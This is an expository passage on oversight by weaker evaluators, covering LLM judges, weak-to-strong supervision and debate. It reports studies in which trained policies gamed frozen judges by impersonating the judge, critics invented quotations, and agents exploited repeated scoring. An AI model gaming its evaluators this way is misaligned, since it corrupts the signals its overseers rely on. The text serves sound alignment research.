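A judge that has to commit to its own answer before grading can't recognize a correct answer it couldn't find itself. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge and understated that of stronger ones.

Suppose an agent can solve 90% of a set of problems and the judge only 30%. Even if the agent answers as well as it can, the judge rejects at least 60 correct answers in every hundred. The agent would score 100% by giving whatever answer the judge would give, but its accuracy would then fall to 30%, a loss equal to the difference between their solving accuracies. The capability gap therefore matters again, in a way that premise 4 doesn't describe, because a more capable agent learns from the reward to repeat the judge's mistakes. If the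 judge is the better solver, imitating it makes the agent more accurate.

Zhou found a related limit in programming, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and chose among them using its own judgments. Choosing the best of 16 instead of taking a single draw raised average overrating from 0.20 to 0.59 but hardly changed the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution before judging raised overrating slightly, to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same step reduced overrating from 0.38 to 0.23.

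*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the remedy with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and a search kept the programs with the best combined score from visible tests and the judge. In each run, Gozel counted how many of 96 programs received a high score but failed hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge commits first, two runs |
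|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading written durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the judge's own solution was correct, and committing first removed the exploit. On the second, the judge's solution accepted badly formed durations. With the ordinary judge, both runs had ended with fully correct programs, so the agent could solve the task. When the judge committed first, one run ended with programs that passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's own solution, while the evaluator gave them 0.99 out of 1.

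A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did much better on the interval task, even without committing first. Only 4 of the 96 programs in its run received a high score but failed hidden tests. Haiku 4.5 had solved that task in all three of its own attempts, while Opus 4.8 had solved it in one of three. Skill at the task predicted the result better than size or general ability did. The experiment covered only four small tasks, and the agent solved two of them so easily that there was nothing to exploit. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

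Gozel recommends testing the judge before relying on it, by having it solve a few of the tasks and checking its solutions against hidden tests. This takes little effort for short programs, but it requires a gold standard for the same kind of task. Nobody can run this check for work that neither the judge nor any available person can do.

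## The comparison with weak-to-strong supervision

The objection from the capability gap depends on a weak evaluator being a poor guide for a stronger agent. Experiments on *weak-to-strong supervision* seem to contradict this, because a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers often becomes more accurate than the weaker model. If the same holds for human models, a frozen model of an ordinary person might be good enough to train an agent more capable than any person. But in most of these experiments, the weak model only labels a fixed set of examples and never scores the strong model's output.

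### A student more accurate than its supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of a human supervisor and a much larger one in place of a more capable AI system. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. This *weak supervisor* then labelled a new set of examples, making some mistakes, and the large model, the *student*, trained on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a *strong ceiling*. With the weak supervisor as the baseline, the performance gap recovered is

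(student − weak supervisor)/(strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 72% and a ceiling at 80% give 12/20, or 0.6.

The models were from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, the measure of the capability gap here. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination, but the share of the gap they recovered depended on the task.

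| Task | Share recovered with plain training | As the student gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

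The share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers can fall without the student becoming less accurate. If the supervisor stays at 60% and the ceiling rises from 80% to 90% while the share falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the student stays at 72%. In chess, the students' accuracy levelled off roughly like this as the gap widened.

The third task, reward modelling, is the closest to building an evaluator, and it gave the weakest results. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 75%, recovering 10% of the gap would put the student at 61.5%. The ceiling was a model trained on people's preferences, so full recovery would mean that the student predicts those preferences as well as a model trained on them directly. The task can't show whether a student would avoid the mistakes that people make.

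Burns and colleagues improved some of these figures. On the language tasks, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when it differs from the label. This raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. In chess, passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped, which is a form of the bootstrapping that Arbital described. Intermediate models helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. In reward modelling, training the student on the conversations first, without ratings, added 10 to 20 percentage points.

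### Gains that depend on the models and the data

The effect also appears when the strong model has to act. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained strong models on a weak model's records of its attempts at interactive tasks, including simulated online shopping and household chores. The strong models consistently outperformed the weak one. Arranging successful and failed attempts in a tree and searching it for the best combination of steps improved the results further.

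The largest recent gain came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

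Several of the agents' methods relied heavily on what the student already represented. One, which recovered 0.75, kept only the half of the labels that best fitted the student's internal representation of the examples, for instance because similar examples had the same label. Another, which recovered 0.78, estimated where the supervisor was unreliable and gave more weight to the student's own predictions there. When Wen and colleagues tried this second method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with production data, the improvement was within noise. They blame the weak preferences they extracted from the larger model, and suspect that a better extraction method would help.

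The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. On mathematics problems, they found that the most frequent answer was often correct, which let them predict labels without using the supervisor. Wen and colleagues therefore reserved the mathematics and programming tasks for testing methods found on other tasks. The best method worked on both, while a second worked in mathematics but failed in programming. High recovery on one dataset is thus weak evidence that a method will do well on another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines the same problem for weak-to-strong reward models when the preferences they must predict change.

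### Why the student does not copy every mistake

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already given the student most of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code can probably also tell whether the code does what the user asked. The labels only have to indicate that this skill is the one wanted, and they can do that even if many of them are wrong.

The supervisor's mistakes may also be difficult to learn. Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to memorize them. In an experiment with artificial mistakes, students generalized better when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

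Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let H be the supervisor's label for an example, E the student's prediction and W the correct value. Then

mean of (E − W)² ≤ mean of (H − W)² − mean of (E − H)²

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount of their disagreement, which Charikar and colleagues call the *misfit*. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 4 and the misfit is 1.5, the student's error is at most 2.5.

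The proof represents each function as a point, and the functions the student can learn form a region. Training picks the point in the region nearest to the supervisor's labels. If the truth also lies in the region, and the region is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

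Under the theorem, how much the student improves on its supervisor depends on whether it can represent the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a repair plan's worth is a linear function of its safety margin, and the student can learn only linear functions of that margin. A supervisor that marks neat plans 2 points too high and untidy ones 2 points too low has a mean squared error of 4. If neatness is unrelated to the safety margin, the student can't represent it, so its best line passes through the correct values. The misfit is 4 and the student's error is zero. But if the supervisor gives half a point too much for each unit of safety margin, the student can copy the mistake exactly, so the misfit is zero and the student is no more accurate than the supervisor.

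A student that can learn a wider range of functions could also learn to reward neatness, so greater capacity can reduce the gain. Charikar and colleagues treat a model's strength as how well it represents the data, and they found that with few examples a less expressive model can have the better representation. In their experiments, the gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, which Burns and colleagues used for most of their tasks.

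The theorem takes all its averages over one fixed distribution of examples. It limits the student's average error on examples like those the supervisor labelled, but a student with a small average error can still be badly wrong on rare or unfamiliar ones.

### When the student learns to predict the supervisor

The training objective rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits these labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and perform no better. In their experiments, students trained briefly on limited data, which kept them from learning many of the supervisor's mistakes.

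They still saw the student begin to imitate its supervisor. When the gap in computation was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the recovery in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires correct labels, which a designer who depends on a weak supervisor doesn't have. The added reward for confidence reduced the imitation, but it can also strengthen a student's confident mistakes. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li propose using only some of the weak labels, because others harm the student.

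A student model may find it easier to imitate its supervisor when the supervisor is human. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they become good at predicting what people think and say, whereas the students in these experiments had not trained to predict small language models. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic. A student trained on human labels might learn to predict what people believe, like the reporter in the vault example that answers with what a person would conclude from the footage.

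"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives a second reason its results may be too optimistic. Much of what the student models knew about their tasks had probably appeared in human writing, which may have made that knowledge easy to elicit. Knowledge that no one has written down could be harder to elicit. In a partial check, AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised newer vision models that had never seen image labels, and the newer models still became much more accurate than AlexNet.

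### Mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

A student's remaining mistakes matter more if they are concentrated where the supervisor can't recognize them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested for this by giving the student a second aim that conflicted with the supervisor's. The supervisor labelled which of two replies was less harmful. In one version of the experiment, the student also earned a reward for preferring the harmful reply more strongly whenever it already preferred it. In another, the student trained on examples of helpfulness at the same time, which can conflict with harmlessness.

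Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a confidence of at least 75%. They then looked at the cases that the student got right without the second aim and wrong with it. The *deception score* is the share of these cases that the student's base model knew and the supervisor didn't. If there are 100 such cases, and the base model knew 30 that the supervisor didn't, the score is 0.3.

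In the reward-modelling experiments, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. The score rose as the student became stronger and fell as the supervisor became stronger, with the other model held fixed in each case. The gap account predicts both results, and a test of it should vary the two models separately, as these experiments did. The pattern also held for students trained on which reply the supervisor preferred but not on its confidence.

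The word "deception" suggests more than the score measures. A stronger student knows more cases that the supervisor doesn't, so even if it spoils answers at random, more of the spoiled answers will be in those cases. Yang and colleagues recognized this, but they found that the score grew faster than the proportion of such cases and concluded that stronger models are probably more inclined to deceive.

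A simpler explanation could account for at least part of the difference. Suppose the second aim overturns answers only in the 40% of cases where the supervisor is unsure, because the labels give the student least guidance there. If a stronger student knows three quarters of those cases instead of half, the cases that only the student knows rise from 20% to 30% of the total. The deception score rises by more in percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.75, although the student is no more inclined to mislead anyone.

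Yang and colleagues also tried giving the student only correct, confident labels, which didn't lower the score. Lack of guidance would explain this result as well, since the student gets no labels for the cases where the supervisor is unsure. Adding an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the score, but much of the problem remained.

Whatever the cause, the harm occurs where a weak supervisor is least able to see it, and more of it occurs there as the capability gap widens. This supports premise 4, that a less capable evaluator can't notice what is wrong. It doesn't show that an agent would find such faults by optimizing the evaluator's score, because these students never produced outputs for the supervisor to score, and the experimenters gave them the conflicting aim.

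### The same supervisor as a source of rewards

The student gains nothing by discovering a kind of answer that would fool its supervisor, because the supervisor has already labelled the examples and those labels don't change. A frozen evaluator's parameters don't change either, but it scores each new output, so an agent that discovers such an answer earns a higher reward and produces more like it.

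Suppose a supervisor accepts or rejects repair plans reliably, except that it accepts any plan with an inspection certificate, even a forged one. Of the 10,000 plans it labels, 10 are unsound and have forged certificates, and it judges the rest correctly. The flaw does almost no harm when the supervisor is used only as a source of labels, because a student that trains on them and copies every mistake is still right on 99.9% of similar plans.

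Now the same supervisor rewards an agent that can write a sound plan for 60% of its tasks. Without certificates, the supervisor accepts 60% of the agent's plans. If the agent sometimes attaches a forged certificate, training reinforces the habit until nearly every plan has one. The supervisor then accepts nearly all the plans, although at most 60% are sound, and the reward no longer gives the agent any reason to write sound plans. The same flaw affected only one plan in a thousand when other people chose the plans.

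Light selection seldom finds a flaw as rare as the one in the earlier case, where the evaluator overrated one output in a thousand. But reinforcement learning can make a rare output more than a thousand times as common, so a supervisor's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is weak evidence of how well its scores will work as a reward.

### Training on a weaker judge's score

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger model on a weaker model's scores for competition-style mathematics. The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer and voted eight times on whether the final result was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out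 problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

The policy's best accuracy on the held-out problems was 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. With the judge's accuracy of 66.7% as the baseline and 77.3% as the ceiling, the recovery formula gives (72.6 − 66.7)/(77.3 − 66.7), or about 0.56. Training on a weak judge's scores can therefore bring out ability that the judge lacks, just as training on weak labels can.

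With further training, the policy's accuracy fell even as its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern when students began to imitate their supervisors, and in both cases nobody can find the point of peak accuracy without correct answers. But the student lost accuracy by learning mistakes in its labels, whereas the policy learned to produce solutions that the judge assessed incorrectly. Kenton and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer when a critic argued against each solution.

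Exploitation was faster still with a weaker judge, though that comparison changes the judge's quality along with the gap.

The smallest judge in Wang's experiment produced no such gain. The policy's accuracy never rose by more than 0.3 percentage points when averaged over runs, and by step 150 it had fallen from 61% to 46.5%, well below the judge's own. One likely reason is that Wang's policy had less unused ability to bring out, since even training on correct answers helped it only modestly. Kenton and colleagues chose a policy with much more room to improve.

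Some judges have stayed reliable for longer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained on ordinary judges' scores severely exploited those judges. Policies trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned before scoring improved according to both their own judge and the gold standard, a 120-billion-parameter judge. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000, then much faster. Since the gold standard was another language model, the rise could partly reflect outputs that both judges overrate, as happened with the answers in Zhou's experiment.

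*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) could compare its judge's scores with correct answers. The judge gives a calibrated probability that an answer is right, and over 100 training steps the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. With a simpler judge built on the same model, the average stayed 9 to 13 points below. A judge can accept wrong answers and still give an average reward below the true accuracy, if it rejects enough right ones. But the difference stayed flat for the calibrated judge, which suggests that no exploit was spreading, at least over a fairly short run.

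### A human model as the student

A model that learns from a person's ratings is a student of a weak supervisor. The theorem by Charikar and colleagues uses the same quantities, E, H and W, as the earlier division of the evaluator's error. In those terms, weak-to-strong generalization happens when the prediction error, E − H, cancels some of the human error, H − W.

In the pier example, the engineer gives the plan with the corroding bolts a 9, but it deserves a 2. A large network whose pretraining covered corrosion might still give the plan a 4 after training on her ratings. Its error in predicting her rating is −5, which offsets part of her own error of 7 and leaves the plan overrated by 2 points instead of 7.

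But a designer who wants a faithful human model would count the 4 as a failure to predict the engineer, and would train on more ratings until the network also gave a 9. Faithful prediction therefore conflicts with weak-to-strong generalization. A designer who prefers weak-to-strong generalization has to decide which of the network's disagreements with the engineer are corrections. The network could also give a sound plan a 4 because it has learned something false about steel, and only someone who knows the plan's true worth can distinguish that error from a correction.

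Weak-to-strong supervision thus partly answers the objection. An evaluator trained on human ratings may judge better than the humans who gave them, especially if it learned the relevant facts in pretraining. The evidence is strongest for classification with known answers and weakest for reward modelling, where the student learned mainly what its supervisor could already predict.

An evaluator that has surpassed its human raters still makes errors. Burns and colleagues did not study the reinforcement learning step and list optimizing a weak-to-strong reward model as a question for future work.

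If the evaluator has to be as large as the agent to correct human mistakes, designers may well build both from the same pretrained model. This would close the capability gap as measured by size, but the two models would probably share many false beliefs. Where one of those beliefs had led the evaluator to depart from the human ratings, the agent could score well by acting on a belief it already held.

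## Helping a weaker evaluator with critics and proofs

An evaluator doesn't always have to find the agent's faults unaided, so it may notice them even if it is less capable than the agent, contrary to premise 4. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. On other tasks, a second AI system as capable as the agent can act as a critic and point out a fault that the evaluator only has to confirm. If either approach works, a model of an ordinary person might be able to score a much more capable agent.

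### A check that works against any agent

Checking the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) takes much less arithmetic than computing it. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The evaluator picks a column r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is the product, the two always match. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while one check takes at most 3 million.

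Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but an agent submits C, which is correct except that its last entry is 51. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the check catches it. Two of the four choices of r reveal the error.

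Any wrong C passes a single check at most half the time. The difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Row i of Dr equals that entry times the jth number in r, plus a sum that doesn't involve the jth number. At most one of the jth number's two possible values, 0 and 1, makes this total zero, and C passes only if every row of Dr is zero. Twenty independent checks all miss the error with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

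The proof makes no assumption about how the agent produced C, so the limit holds however capable the agent is. Computer scientists call this property *soundness*. A check is sound if it rarely accepts a false claim, no matter what the party making the claim (the *prover*) does. A useful check also needs *completeness*, meaning an honest prover with a true claim nearly always passes.

Soundness is a much stronger property than a low false-positive rate. A judge's false-positive rate is an average over the wrong outputs that a particular agent produces, and training can shift the agent towards wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Repeating the judgment may not help either. If a judge has an independent 30% chance of accepting a wrong solution each time it looks, it will accept that solution all eight times in about one case in 15,000. But if the same 30% of wrong solutions fool the judge every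 time, the false-positive rate is still 30% after eight looks.

Freivalds' test also depends on choosing r after the agent has committed to its answer. A frozen evaluator can keep the same rule, but it must draw new random columns for each check. If it reused the same 20 columns, the test would no longer be sound, because an agent could learn to produce wrong products that pass all of them. For matrices with 1,000 columns, each row of the error would only have to satisfy 20 equations in 1,000 unknowns.

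A long search can still find a wrong answer that passes. An agent that submits a million wrong products has up to a 61% chance that at least one passes all 20 checks. Ten more checks reduce this to less than 0.1%. Each time the number of attempts doubles, the evaluator needs only one more check per product to keep this chance from rising.

Programs that check formal proofs have a similar strength, since they accept a proof only if every step follows the rules. But they check only the statement someone wrote down. A proof that a pier can carry a given load doesn't account for corrosion unless the statement includes it, so an agent could exploit gaps in the specification instead of errors in the proof.

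### From proofs to debates

*Interactive proofs* extend the idea to much harder problems by letting the verifier question the prover. A theorem shows that a fast verifier can check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation itself would take exponentially long. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem applies only to mathematically precise tasks. It fails for computations that rely on human judgments, which a verifier can ask for but can't analyse like a formula. Efficient checking becomes possible again if two provers compete.

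In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had proposed such a competition as a way to train AI systems. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

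A debate over counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose one debater says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The judge asks how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15. The true counts are four and two, so the debater has to lie about one half, and says four and three. The opponent points to the second half. The debater splits that half, and the opponent again points to the false part, until the debater has to claim that a single number, say 15, is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. About 30 rounds would be enough to settle a dispute about the number of primes below a billion.

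In this example the opponent has to count primes to know which half to challenge, but the judge doesn't. Debate therefore replaces the gap between agent and evaluator with a gap between agent and critic, which is easier to close because a designer can use a copy of the agent as the critic.

Irving and colleagues also considered models that predict the human judge's verdicts. They expected that such a model could be less capable than the debaters, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. In a small experiment, two competing agents chose a few pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to the judge, an image classifier that had to recognize the digit. With six pixels, the competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Neither agent could lie about a pixel, though, so the judge had reliable evidence, which arguments in ordinary language may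 not provide.

Later theory reduced the judge's work. In the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the reasoning is, and the honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation even if the opponent has an unlimited amount. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Their main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single faulty step. For a computation with about a million logical operations, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify that step, and one each for its two inputs and claimed result.

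### Which human judgments have this structure

The theory requires the agent to write out its reasoning in steps that a person could check, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long contract in which one misplaced comma could cost millions. Nobody can read every draft closely, but a person can decide a dispute about one clause. The load calculation for the pier also fits, because a critic can point to the line where a beam's length drops by two metres. It's harder to see how to break down a judgment about whether the finished pier would be pleasant to use.

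The theory also treats the person's judgment of each step as the standard of truth. Repeating the question can correct random mistakes, but a debater can exploit persistent ones. Suppose a judge always wrongly rejects the same 1% of sound steps. A sound argument with 1,000 steps then contains about ten that the judge would reject, and a critic that knows which they are can defeat the argument. If the judge also accepts 1% of false steps, a dishonest agent can try to choose one of those as the single false step in its argument.

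Debate can therefore help more easily with gaps in a person's knowledge than with errors in their judgment. A critic could correct the engineer's mark for the bolts by showing her a corrosion table for the alloy. But reminding her that the new steps keep wheelchairs off the pier won't change her mark if she still gives access almost no weight.

Even when every step of an argument can be checked, the critic may be unable to find the faulty one. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates with primality testing. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. One of these statements is false,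 but finding it amounts to factoring the number, which may be too hard for both debaters. A critic that challenges a range at random has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false statement.

Under the proposed remedy, the second debater estimates how likely each statement is to be true instead of naming the false one. If it can't tell the thousand ranges apart, it can give an estimate of 99.9% for each and be only slightly off. The first debater then has little to gain from hiding one error among many similar claims. The remedy helps a critic that is as capable as the agent but can't find the hidden error, though it doesn't help a judge who misunderstands the statements.

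### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic can protect a frozen judge during training. In their runs without a critic, described earlier, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. In the debate runs, the same Gemini policy learned to act both as a solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read both texts before voting. If six of its eight votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

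| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. If the gap is measured from the judge's own accuracy instead, training on the judge alone closed 56% of it, and adding the critic raised that to about 75%.

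With a critic, the solver's accuracy levelled off after its peak instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth for much longer. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because the designer no longer has to stop training at the right moment.

Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

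An agent can impersonate the judge without being better than it at mathematics, so this exploit is not good evidence that the capability gap has an effect. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the process prevents it. KataGo's defeat by a much weaker player is consistent with this, but Kenton and colleagues' experiments used only judges of modest ability.

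They also found a possible reason exploits spread so easily. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, rewards from correct answers carried over poorly to new problems, while rewards from the judge carried over better. They suggest that one trick can work on a judge whatever the question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

The evidence comes from three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with correct answers. The calculation behind the difference in peak accuracy treats several answers to the same problem as independent, so it overstates how certain that difference is. The debate runs also trained more slowly, with a quarter of the learning rate and half of each batch devoted to the solver. Slower training alone would delay a decline, so it may explain some of the critic's apparent protection.

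#### A weaker judge and another round

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this judge faster, and a single critique protected it less than it had the normal judge. When the solver could also reply to the critique, the judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

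The extra round made no difference to the normal judge. This suggests that debate can make up for some weakness in an evaluator, which the reply depends on. But the gain came from behaviour a designer would not want. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, while the solver answered with capital letters and accusations.

#### Help that did not work

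Making the solver's work easier to check did not stop it from exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues had the solver divide its solution into short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The solver also exploited the judge faster when the judge was asked to choose the better of two solutions, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness.

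In preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the solver and critic have to learn together. But they also cite work by Gould and others that used best-of-N selection instead of training. In that work, having a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing it added little. Choosing the best of 20 samples is much weaker optimization than a full training run, so a fixed critic may be enough until the solver has learned to get around it.

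### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic's reward also comes from the judge, so the critic can learn to exploit the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the critic's length, it wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, apparently because length swayed the judge. They also report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects every solution, sound or not, the solver always gets the same reward and has nothing to learn from.

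Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this collapse, but critics still used bold type and capitals and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues accept some of this because they keep only the solver's answer after training. They compare the critic to a determined lawyer who looks for every possible weakness. Yet a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake, the kind a more capable agent would be expected to make. Kenton and colleagues think exploitation by the critic is likely unless designers restrict the players.

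In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and others also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When the critic had two turns, it first agreed with the solution and then criticized it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

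These two results are compatible because a judge can reject most sound solutions and still accept them more often than unsound ones. Suppose a critic's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance of sound solutions from 90% to 30%, and of unsound ones from 50% to 10%. The judge now rejects most sound solutions, but the solver is still three times as likely to be rewarded for a sound solution as for an unsound one. The effect on training depends on whether the critic preserves that difference. The solver in this work had also mastered most of its problems before the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, so some of the improvement may have been ability that the limit had hidden.

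A critic could in principle earn its reward by telling the truth, but only if the judge responds to it. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using the correct answers, and it learned reasonably well. Another critic, rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. The policy could recognize many of the errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them.

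### When a critic improves the verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. One model proposed an answer, a copy of that model agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles and involved no training.

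Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table shows the judge's macro-F1, a measure of verdict quality that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Proposer argues alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
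| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

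The critic clearly helped in four of the eight cases, compared with letting the judge read only the answer. In mathematics, some of its apparent benefit came from a poor baseline, since all three judges did worse when the proposer argued for its answer than when it gave no argument.

In the original five cases, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims independently. In the three cases where it helped, the judge's false-positive rate was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than under consultancy. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's assessment instead of testing it. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own check in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, compared with 16% to 31%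 with one.

A judge could benefit from a critic that was much better at solving the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while its critic solved 62.5%, and it improved more than any other judge in the table. The critic also helped with the two larger Qwen models, which were much closer in ability, at 65.2% and 73.7% on the programming problems. The gpt-oss models were about equally close, but the critic made no difference. The benefit depended on whether the critic knew something about the answer that the judge could use. A critic more capable than the judge can therefore help it evaluate an agent that is also more capable than the judge.

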